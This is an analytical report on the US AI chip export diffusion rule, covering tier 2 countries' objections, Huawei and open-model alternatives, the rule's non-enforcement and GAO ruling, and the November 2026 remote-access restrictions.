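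These countries mainly stood to lose investment in very large data centres, many of them foreign-owned. The 7% limit on cloud companies was the limit most likely to affect such projects, including Oracle's in Malaysia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have dropped it, arguing that it added little security beyond the 25% limit for all of tier 2 and the conditions on each site. They may underrate it, because a company that has to spread its chips over four countries loses fewer of them if one host government seizes a data centre.

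Smuggling is also the best argument for including countries that nobody suspected. After BIS controlled exports to the Middle East and Central Asia, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect further controls there to push it on to India or Latin America. With a worldwide requirement, BIS would not have to add controls each time smuggling moved. But this argument only shows that BIS needed to know where chips were going. It could have required licences or reports from Portugal without limiting how many chips Portugal bought. Smugglers could also still have tried the eighteen countries that had no limit.

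The Gulf states were negotiating before the rule existed. Besides the talks over G42, the Biden administration had failed to reach a broader agreement with the UAE's government. When the Trump administration prepared to drop the rule, it planned to keep the older controls on the Gulf and was considering new ones for Malaysia and Thailand. So these countries could not count on the unrestricted access that Poland and Portugal would regain.

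### Which complaints more chips could answer

The governments and their supporters were objecting to different things, and the reward in the rule, a doubled allocation, addressed only one of them.

| Complaint | Clear example | Would a doubled allocation have answered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of status | Poland, a "loyal ally" in the second group | No |
| Lost investment | India's gigawatt data centre | In part |
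| Unexplained criteria | Parmelin's questions | No |
| No route to tier 1 | All of tier 2 | No |
| Division of the EU's single market | German resale to Poland | No |

BIS could easily have fixed two of these problems by telling each government privately why its country was in tier 2 and by writing a procedure for moving up. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommend saying openly that a country can change groups as part of a deal, which they think would increase American leverage and weaken the impression that the policy was meant to exclude the Global South permanently. They would leave the exact requirements vague to keep room for bargaining. This approach would have answered the complaint about the missing route, but without exact requirements Parmelin would still not have known what to offer.

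Raising a country's chip allocation would have done little to repair its loss of status. Polskie Radio reported in *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in 'second tier'* (2025) that Poland was now grouped with Mongolia and Nigeria. Polish ministers would have heard the same comparison even if Poland had been allocated 100,000 chips.

### Were the limits as tight as the critics said?

Defenders of the rule had a good answer to the complaint about investment. The White House pointed to the licence-free small orders and the higher limits for approved companies, and estimated that tier 1 cloud companies could install hundreds of thousands of chips in other countries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy agree that most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 such chips. Known plans and installations mostly support the defenders' answer. The table below counts each processor as an H100, except that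 the Jamnagar figure is based on the power estimate above.

| Installed or planned capacity | H100s | Share of the basic country allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's planned state supercomputer | 1,000 | 2% |
| Poland's use in January 2025 | under 5,000 | under 10% |
| First stage of the IndiaAI Mission | 10,000 | 20% |
| Switzerland's Alps supercomputer | 10,752 | 22% |
| Jamnagar data centre at full size | about 700,000 | 1,400% |

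These figures come from single projects and one minister's estimate, not national totals, and chips installed before 2025 did not count against the allocation. Still, the figures are far enough below the limit to suggest that most of these countries had room for several years. A commentary in Business & Finance opposed the limits but acknowledged that most countries in Central and Eastern Europe could not yet reach them.

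The main uncertainty is how fast Poland's stock of chips would have grown. Suppose it had 5,000 H100s at the start of 2025, the most that Standerski's figure allows. If the stock doubled every year, Poland would add 35,000 by the end of 2027 and stay within its allocation. If it tripled every year, Poland would add 40,000 by the end of 2026 and pass the limit in 2027. Standerski's forecast that the limit would cause no trouble for two years but become a problem later was therefore reasonable for a fast-growing country, though small orders and approved companies would have delayed the problem.

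Some critics also thought the small-order exception was too generous. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that a company could set up several shell organisations and collect 1,700 H100s a year through each. They would have cut the limit to about 300 and doubled it each year for three years. That lower limit would have required a licence for Israel's 1,000-processor computer, the kind of public research project the exception was for.

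The defence holds for most countries, but it also means they had no use for a doubled allocation. India could have used the extra chips, but they would have covered only a small part of Jamnagar. The offer was most attractive to countries in between, which had several large buyers but no approved company, and there were probably few of these in early 2025.

### Did any government bargain for better terms?

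Poland was the first of several countries to contest their placement between January and May 2025. Within days, its foreign ministry obtained an American promise of consultations "on both political and technical levels." In February, Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025) reported that talks with the Trump administration would run until mid-May. Gawkowski raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance at the Paris AI summit that month. According to a wire story on the site Froggyweb, Standerski said the Biden administration had been "unable to provide us with a specific reason" for Poland's placement. He found the Trump administration "very constructive" and saw "a big chance" of reaching tier 1.

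In April, Switzerland's economic affairs secretariat confirmed that it had hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, to help the country gain full access to AI chips, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* reports. Swiss newspapers said that the contract also covered lobbying against the 31% tariff that Trump had just announced on Swiss goods.

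The rule created leverage by putting these governments under pressure to negotiate. But Poland asked for tier 1 and Switzerland for full access, and neither publicly sought the doubled allocation. Israel's defence ministry asked for more freedom, and India had a separate partnership at head-of-government level. These governments were trying to get out of the scheme, while BIS had expected them to accept security conditions in return for a better position inside it. Some may have discussed assurances in private, but BIS had accepted none when it stopped enforcing the rule.

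This is weak evidence about whether such an inducement can work. The government that made the offer left office a week later, and its successor soon signalled that it would change the rule. The limits were not yet binding, and four months is a short time to negotiate a security agreement when the G42 deal alone had taken months. A sensible government would have waited. In May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, and PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland* reported the result Gawkowski had wanted. Poland got it without giving assurances under the rule.

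### What it costs to rank allies in public

BIS had to publish some kind of list, because exporters have to know which countries they need a licence for. It had published country groups for years without objections from Polish ministers. The diffusion rule was different because it based large differences in treatment on a single ranking and described the top group as the countries whose interests were aligned with America's.

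A public ranking also makes a deal harder to defend at home. Gawkowski had called Poland's place on the list "unjustified". If he had then offered concessions for a larger allocation, he would have been giving something up to improve a position that he said Poland should never have been in. A confidential limit would have left him freer to bargain. If Washington had promoted Poland alone, Romania and the Czech Republic would have had a stronger grievance.

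The longer-term risk was that tier 2 countries would rely less on the United States. CSIS expected this to happen through a slow drift rather than "open rebellion", much as Western governments had tried to reduce their dependence on China. The commentary in Business & Finance noted that Hungary had received 44% of Chinese direct investment in Europe in 2023, and suggested that its neighbours might also look for other partners as their needs grew. This remained a prediction, because four months was too short for any such drift to show.

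The diplomatic damage was easier to see. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the rule's basic structure made sense, but they still considered the impression that Washington was shutting out its partners a serious harm. The Trump administration cited similar harm when it dropped the rule, though it also had an interest in blaming its predecessor.

EU officials raised a similar objection after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds. The European Commission warned that measures against AI risks "should not be discriminatory against partners". Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). She had used almost the same words about chips seventeen months earlier.

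## What access was worth when other suppliers existed

A tier 2 government that refused to give assurances would still have had choices beyond its basic allocation. Its companies could have bought Chinese chips, rented computing power from a foreign cloud company, or used models that others had trained and published. The relief on offer was worth the difference between what the country could do with that relief and the best it could do without it.

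### A numerical example

Suppose a country has used up its allocation of 50,000 H100s and its companies want 50,000 more, at about $25,000 each. Each chip earns $35,000 over its working life after running costs, a gain of $10,000 over its price. If the companies have no other source, doubling the allocation is worth 50,000 × $10,000 = $500 million to them.

If the buyer instead bought Ascend chips from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, it would gain only $4,000 from the same amount of computing, because the chips are slower and it would have to rewrite its software. Renting the same computing from an American cloud company would leave the buyer with $7,000, because the cloud company would take part of the profit.

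| Best alternative to the extra 50,000 H100s | Gain from the alternative | Value of the relief |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500 million |
| Huawei chips equal to 2,000 H100s | $8 million | $492 million |
| Huawei chips equal to 50,000 H100s | $200 million | $300 million |
| Rented computing equal to 50,000 H100s | $350 million | $150 million |

If the assurances cost the country the equivalent of $350 million, it should sign when Huawei can replace only 2,000 of the H100s, but refuse when Huawei or a cloud company can replace all of them. These gains are invented, but they show why the dispute over the caps was largely about quantity. Inferior chips take away much of the relief's value if their maker can deliver enough of them, but hardly any if it can deliver only a few thousand.

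### Why critics expected the caps to weaken American leverage

Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, wrote that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", according to TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash*. Nvidia had more sales to lose than anyone. Two think-tank researchers, John Villasenor at Brookings and Barath Harithas at CSIS, set out the argument more fully. It runs roughly as follows:

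1. The caps make American chips scarce and expensive in tier 2.
2. Buyers there look for computing power that does not depend on an American licence.
3. Their orders give rival suppliers money and experience, while American companies lose sales that would have paid for research.
4. The rivals improve, so the next American offer of access is worth less.

Brookings expected each approved cloud company to concentrate on about three large markets, such as India and Brazil, and leave most other countries with few chips. It expected countries with money and skills, including Israel and the UAE, to respond by building supply chains outside American jurisdiction and forming closer technology ties with China. Building those supply chains would have been slow, since nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American tools.

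CSIS thought that tier 2 countries might prefer a "Third Way" that avoided dependence on either the United States or China. They could pool resources and design modest chips for particular industrial tasks, perhaps using RISC-V, a chip architecture that anyone may use without a licence. CSIS conceded that most AI work on RISC-V was at an early stage. It thought the caps would hold only while complying cost less than switching, other chips stayed too inefficient even for mid-range work, and China progressed more slowly than the United States expected.

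Open models offered another way round the rule. It exempted published weights, so CSIS argued that it gave tier 2 countries a reason to favour open development. But CSIS also noted that a company renting chips for a very large training run cannot prove in advance that it will publish the result, so a cautious cloud provider might turn it away. Tier 2 developers were more likely to build on the open models China was already giving away.

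Critics of the rule disagreed about how far behind China was. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that China was "very, very close", but judged that Chinese chipmakers were probably still a few years behind.

### The case for using the advantage while it lasted

Supporters of the rule accepted that the advantage might be temporary. Goujon and colleagues describe the rule's logic as restricting chips worldwide, using exemptions as leverage, and locking in dependence on American technology before China had enough chips to offer an alternative. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, similarly called computing power a "strategic leverage point".

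In a discussion with Heim published as ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the RAND consultant Jimmy Goodrich said that China had one or perhaps two factories making advanced chips and was struggling to fill orders from its own companies, such as Baidu and Tencent. Nobody had found a data centre outside China that ran Chinese chips on the scale of even 10,000 H100s. A company in Thailand would also have needed engineers who could move its programs from CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, to Huawei's MindSpore, and Goodrich doubted it could find them. Heim had found about 260 AI systems with known hardware in a database, and two of them had been trained on Huawei's Ascend chips.

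Goodrich expected that countries wanting to avoid licences would buy Nvidia's H20, which was below the control threshold and good enough for running models. Like any alternative, the H20 would have made the relief less valuable, but buying it would not have helped Huawei. Critics who argued that scarcity would push countries to rival suppliers did not address this possibility.

Both men qualified their case. Heim said the policy was most likely to fail if officials assumed that China's weakness would last, and he wanted the intelligence agencies to keep watching for Chinese exports. Goodrich compared the policy to a "house of cards" that would fall if China obtained the equipment to make advanced chips. In its April comment to BIS, CNAS (2025) supported the rule's security aims "despite its risks", and Anthropic asked the government to preserve and strengthen the rule. Anthropic competes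 with Chinese developers, so it too had a commercial interest in the outcome.

If the alternatives are going to improve, the best time to sell access is early. In the example, the relief falls in value from $492 million to $300 million as Huawei's capacity grows. A government whose assurances cost it $350 million, which would then exceed the value of the relief, would have reason to withdraw them. Selling early works best for promises that are hard to reverse, such as replacing a Huawei network. CSIS thought reliance on American cloud services would also be hard to reverse, because a customer that left would have to move its data, rebuild its applications and retrain its staff.

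### How many chips Huawei could spare

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. SemiAnalysis projected 1.8 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, according to CSIS. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the year's production at about 200,000, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance*. Part of the gap may come from how people count, since each 910C combines two 910B processors in one package.

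Even SemiAnalysis's higher figure for Huawei's 2025 output left little for export. CSIS gives the 910B's speed as 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, against about 989 trillion for an H100, so replacing 50,000 H100s would take between 124,000 and 177,000 910Bs. A tier 2 country matching a doubled allocation with 910Bs would have needed most of Huawei's 2025 output by Lutnick's figure, or 7% to 10% of it by SemiAnalysis's. Ten such countries would have needed several times that output by Lutnick's figure, or roughly 70% to 98% of it by SemiAnalysis's.

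China's chip output grew in 2026. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the think tank AEI, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expected China to make millions of high-end processor dies that year with older equipment that the export controls had not kept out. But they also wrote that Huawei's production was still a fraction of the American-led total, which left Chinese AI companies short of computing power to serve users abroad. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* estimates that Huawei makes 750,000 of its newest chips a year, which together have less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce.

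The gap in existing computing power is smaller than the gap in production, partly because China has bought many Nvidia chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China in mid-2026.

The quality of Huawei's chips was also a constraint. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei is probably stuck with a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, and so cannot improve its chips by packing in more transistors as its competitors do. Its main way to add computing power is to make more chips. SMIC, which manufactures them, planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026, according to the newsletter AI Central.

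Chinese customers may take most of the increase in Huawei's output of Ascend chips, leaving fewer for Huawei to offer to Malaysia or Egypt. In December 2026, Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reported that the three companies were changing their spending plans, partly because of new American limits on remote access.

American chips were scarce as well. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes growing backlogs in 2026 for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. A country with permission to buy 50,000 more might have waited a long time for them, which makes the permission worth less. The backlogs also weaken the critics' claim about lost sales, because Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else. That was less certain in January 2025, when Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Western countries did not have enough data-centre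 space for all the chips that tier 2 countries would have bought.

### Huawei's attempts to sell abroad

The first public test came in Malaysia in 2025, when a minister announced a data centre with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and then retracted the announcement, according to TBPN Digest's *National security advisor Divyansh Kaushik on AI diffusion to the Gulf* (2025). Kaushik considered that number of chips inconsequential. In June 2026 the head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business said the company was still only considering Ascend chips for that region, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026).

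Two months later Huawei offered Egypt's government 2,008 chips. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, writes that together they had the capability of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. A single Egyptian buyer could have imported about 450 of Nvidia's GB300s a year under the diffusion rule's small-order exception. By the time of the offer, Huawei had spent more than a year looking for foreign customers without completing a sale.

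Huawei's bid still improved Egypt's position. The State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, and in September Egypt announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion data centre using Nvidia technology (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). If all $1 billion were spent on chips, it would buy about 40,000 H100s, many times what Huawei had offered. Egypt might have got an American data centre anyway, but the order of events suggests that even a small Chinese offer can improve the American one.

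*America’s sanctions are now China’s Huawei sales pitch*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on the Egyptian bid, restates the critics' argument that a replacement for Nvidia only has to meet a customer's immediate needs at first, because sales then pay for improvements. By this argument, even tiny orders from small markets matter. Lee's survey of Chinese technology deals in the Middle East gives some reason for doubt. It found dozens of agreements since 2018 but concluded that they were broad and shallow. Many concerned surveillance or smart cities, and the largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture.

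Malaysia is a more serious case. In September 2026, Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that the government was considering Huawei hardware for a $494 million project meant to give the country more control over its data. According to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026), no government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before, and Malaysia had not yet signed anything. The chip under consideration was the 910C, and the Trump administration had said that using it anywhere could violate American export rules.

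If Malaysia wants control over its data, it may accept a slower chip that offers this control, which an American licence does not. The relief is then worth less to Malaysia than a comparison of chip speeds would suggest.

### Open models as a substitute

Chinese developers did much better with models than with chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the date on which a public closed model first reached the best open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

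Three months is probably a low estimate of the gap. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* measured four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results better indicate how it handles unfamiliar work.

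By any of these measures, relief from the rule's control on closed weights would have been worth little to most countries. A tier 2 company that refused every condition could still have downloaded a model a few months to a year behind the best, and could have used the best closed models through their developers' online services, which the rule permitted. Holding a closed model's weights would have mattered mainly to buyers who had secret data or needed the latest capabilities.

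Open models did not remove the need for chips. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Publishing the weights let other organisations run the model on their own chips. Access to a good free model should shift a country's demand from training clusters towards chips for running the model.

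A country may not need many chips to run a large AI model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 13 H100s, and in practice two servers of eight. The 1,700 H100s in a single small order could run about 100 copies, enough for a large ministry or a group of hospitals but not for a national consumer service.

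In a May 2025 commentary, copied on Longterm Wiki, Heim predicted that Chinese models would catch up with American ones that year while the United States kept its lead in total computing power. He overestimated the progress of Chinese models, but was right that chips would be the more durable American advantage. CSIS correctly predicted that China would become the leading supplier of open models, but the caps cannot have caused this because they never applied.

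### Smuggled and rented chips

The rule offered China no relief, but Chinese companies could get American computing power in other ways. In January 2025, Goodrich said no one really knew what share of the chips going to tier 2 was diverted. He described reports of a sham data centre whose operators waited for Nvidia to inspect the chips and then shipped them all out. A CNAS paper from June 2025 estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is nearly three times a tier 2 country's basic allocation, but the evidence is weak, as the wide range shows.

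Renting chips was easier and often legal. Megaspeed, which operates in Southeast Asia, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to serve Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. At $25,000 a chip, each billion dollars buys 40,000 H100s.

CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, expected TikTok's owner ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If half of that capacity powered H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each, ByteDance would have had access to about 220,000 of them. The forecast predates BIS's November 2026 restrictions on remote access, so the real figure may be much lower.

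These rentals affected how much relief was worth to Malaysia as well as to China. ByteDance's 628 megawatts were about 18% of the capacity that CSIS expected Malaysia to have in 2027. If Washington had asked for assurances that shut out Chinese tenants, Malaysia would have had to weigh the loss of that business against the relief, and the 50,000 extra chips from a doubled allocation would not have replaced it.

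China's government turned down relief from US export controls because the alternatives had become good enough. After the United States cleared Nvidia's H200 for sale in China, Chinese customs officers received orders to block it, AI Central reports, and Lutnick confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from selling it there. Chinese companies still wanted the chips, but their government preferred to direct the demand to domestic suppliers. How much a country's companies value relief can therefore be a poor guide to how much it is worth in a negotiation with their government.

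### What nobody could observe

BIS never enforced the caps, so tier 2 buyers never had to choose between a Chinese chip and no chip. Huawei's failure to complete a foreign sale by August 2026 has at least three possible explanations: it had few chips to spare, customers preferred Nvidia's, or the American warning about Ascend chips put them off. Binding caps would have made it harder for customers to choose Nvidia, but they would not have given Huawei more chips to sell. The production figures are therefore better evidence for Heim and Goodrich's side than Huawei's lack of foreign sales is.

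Those figures cover two years, and the critics mostly predicted slower effects. Villasenor wrote about how the rule would look after a decade. If caps had been in force since 2025, countries such as India and Brazil might by now have been paying for chip projects that would produce nothing until the 2030s. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) makes a similar prediction, that newer controls on third countries will isolate American companies from the world market.

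No government is known to have given assurances in exchange for a larger allocation, so it is also unknown what any of them would have conceded for 50,000 more chips.

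## The rule's withdrawal and the reliability of promised access

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, so any government then negotiating assurances lost its reason to continue. This was good news for tier 2 countries, because their companies could go on buying chips as before. But the larger allocation that the previous administration had offered in January as a reward for assurances no longer had any value.

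Commerce published two versions of the press release. According to GAO, the department wrote that it had "initiated" a rescission in the PDF dated 12 May and that it had "announced" one on the web page of 13 May. An agency repeals a regulation by publishing another, and BIS did not do that for eighteen months, so the diffusion rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS had made one earlier attempt, sending a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrawing it on 13 March, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

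### GAO's decision

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must submit each new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure for disapproving it.

Commerce replied that it had no rule to submit. It said the press release only marked the start of a rulemaking process and told the public how officials would use their enforcement discretion. It relied on *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences.

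GAO treated the two parts of the press release separately in its decision of 12 May 2026. It agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission was not yet final, since Commerce had not taken the steps needed to complete it. But it found that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, because the policy applied to every company covered by the diffusion rule, concerned future conduct and changed official policy. GAO also rejected the use of *Soundboard*, which concerns when a private party can sue an agency, not when Congress can review the agency's actions.

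It was harder to distinguish this from ordinary enforcement discretion. Agencies constantly decide which violations to pursue, and GAO had earlier excused some of these decisions from review. In one case, the Department of Education gave student borrowers twelve months in which missed payments would not count as defaults. The borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing, so their obligations had not changed. Commerce, by contrast, had set aside an entire group of licensing and reporting requirements for everyone, with no end date. It had also told GAO that this would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it difficult to call the policy an internal matter.

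GAO's reasoning is convincing, but its decision had little practical effect. GAO cannot force an agency to submit a rule, and BIS still did not enforce the diffusion rule. Taken literally, the decision meant that the limits on Poland and India had been legally binding for a year while BIS told everyone to ignore them.

### Which requirements still applied?

The more immediate problem for exporters was that the diffusion rule had overwritten the older licence requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations. A seller who looked up the terms for the United Arab Emirates in early 2026 found the diffusion rule, which BIS was not enforcing, instead of the older requirements, which it was applying. The published text still included the exception for small orders, so a seller might reasonably have wondered whether it could use that exception to ship 1,700 H100s to Abu Dhabi.

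BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026, nineteen days after GAO's decision. Greenberg Traurig explained that, for exporters, this mainly meant the licence requirements from before 2025 still applied. But Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty that lasted until November about parts of the diffusion rule that had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations.

Companies that shipped chips to Brazil without a licence in this period were relying on a press release. The US government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a later administration could have pursued shipments made in 2025. It would probably have lost, because the companies had done what the Commerce Department publicly said they could do, but a bank lending a billion dollars for a data centre would want firmer legal assurance.

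### What the November 2026 rule changed

BIS released its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. The text calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, as a recent executive order requires. The rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, several of the licence exceptions and the control on model weights (4E091). It restored the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

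BIS kept the exception for the chip manufacturing supply chain and, more importantly, its authority over foreign-made chips going anywhere in the world. The United States stopped requiring licences for most countries but kept the legal authority it would need to require them again.

The rule also restricted remote access. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. That is less than half what the diffusion rule let a small buyer import every year. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations and about a year to perform 10^25. The threshold is low enough to cover many customers that could not train a frontier model at one site.

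Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among linked data centres, because BIS counts them together. They also need a licence even if they start serving such customers only after the chips arrive. BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see. This exemption will be hard to police, because a Chinese retailer could rent 5,000 H100s in Johor to rank products and then use the same chips to train a language model. The operator therefore has to know what its tenant is doing.

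This was a large change for BIS, which had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster add that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier such data centres. Operators that followed BIS's published advice may therefore have to defend what they did before the rule existed.

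### Licences for five countries

Sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A buyer is exempt if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for BIS to approve its order.

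The Commerce Secretary can add any other country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, calls this kind of discretion over buyers wide. A country not on the list today has no assurance of staying off it.

BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the new rule. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the export control system. The rule's summary includes no reward for a country that prevents evasion. Under the diffusion rule, Malaysia could at least have sought a larger allocation in return for preventing it.

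### Why the rule came when it did

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, according to the Associated Press story *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

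The Commerce Department was also under pressure. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says that the rule followed reporting that the department had ignored chip smuggling and failed to curb Chinese use of overseas data centres. The rule was issued the day President Trump left for China to meet Xi Jinping, and Reuters notes that he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings.

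The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported that a small group was working on the rule, and the House had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the bureau's rule on remote access was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Foreign governments that want chips usually deal with the Commerce Department, which includes BIS. An understanding with the department's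 officials is less reliable if other parts of the government can write its rules.

### What Poland and Brazil could rely on

The table shows whether a local company in Poland or Brazil needed a licence to buy 5,000 H100s, an order too large for the small-order exception.

| Period | Under the written regulation | In practice, Poland | In practice, Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January to 14 May 2025 | Not until the compliance date | No | No |
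| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Yes, in both countries | No | No |
| From 19 November 2026 | Only in Brazil | No | Yes |

For eighteen months, both countries had access that the written regulation denied them. They had promised nothing in return, so when Brazil's companies lost licence-free access in November 2026, Brazil's government could complain about the decision but could not say that the United States had broken an agreement.

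A company that had worked to meet the security conditions would have had a different complaint. A hypothetical Thai telecoms group might have begun replacing its Huawei equipment in February 2025 to qualify as an NVEU. In May, its rivals could have bought the same chips without replacing anything. In November 2026, Thailand was one of the five countries, and the group's new equipment would not have qualified it for the exemption, which required an American headquarters.

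Relief can therefore lose its value if the government that granted it either brings the restriction back or lifts it for everyone, including states that refused the conditions. Lifting it for everyone does not harm a state that has not yet met the conditions. But the possibility gives every state a reason to wait before complying, since the restriction may be lifted anyway.

### How uncertainty lowers the price

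Earlier, a doubled allocation was worth $500 million to a country with no other source of chips, and the assurances cost it $350 million. Now let the chips arrive in five yearly batches, each worth $100 million, and let the country bear the whole cost of its assurances at the start. The first batch is certain. After that, there is a chance *r* each year that the United States ends the arrangement for good. In millions of dollars, the expected value is

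100 × [1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + (1 − r)⁴].

| Yearly chance of losing access | Expected value of the relief | Worth $350 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500 million | Yes |
| 10% | $410 million | Yes |
| 18% | $350 million | Just about |
| 30% | $277 million | No |

Nobody can calculate *r* from one episode. But the United States changed its policy on chip sales to Brazil in January 2025, May 2025 and November 2026, so a Brazilian official would have trouble defending an estimate as low as 10%.

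The result is different if the country can spread its costs. If the assurances cost $70 million a year and end when the access ends, the country gains $30 million each year the arrangement lasts, whatever the value of *r*. A state can reasonably accept inspections, customer reports or a limit on training in return for uncertain access, because it can stop all of these if the chips stop coming. Uncertain access is a poor reason to tear out a telephone network, because the state would have to pay for that up front.

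The United States does best to obtain promises that are hard to reverse before Chinese chips improve, but a cautious government will refuse to exchange such promises for access that might last a year.

### Stronger and weaker forms of promise

The diffusion rule was an agency regulation, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could change its allocations very quickly. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export regulations from the usual requirement to collect comments first and from most court review. BIS used this freedom in both January 2025 and November 2026. It can also use it to help a country, as it did in July 2026 when it moved the UAE into A:5, the favoured group that includes Poland and India (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Four months later, BIS listed a downgrade among the penalties for tolerating evasion, which it could impose with another rule.

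A licence is more definite because it specifies a buyer and a quantity, and the buyer keeps whatever arrives while the licence is valid. But BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without notice. Under the diffusion rule's one-year licences, a company building a data centre over five years would also have had to reapply repeatedly.

The United States has used the same one-year period in a deal with China. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company they owned at least half of. Six weeks later, it suspended this change until 9 November 2026, when the restriction would return unless BIS acted again (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). According to International Trade Insights (2025), the United States had promised the suspension as part of a trade agreement. Such an arrangement gives both sides a regular chance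 to check that the other has kept its word, but it gives a company very little basis for an investment that takes ten years to pay off.

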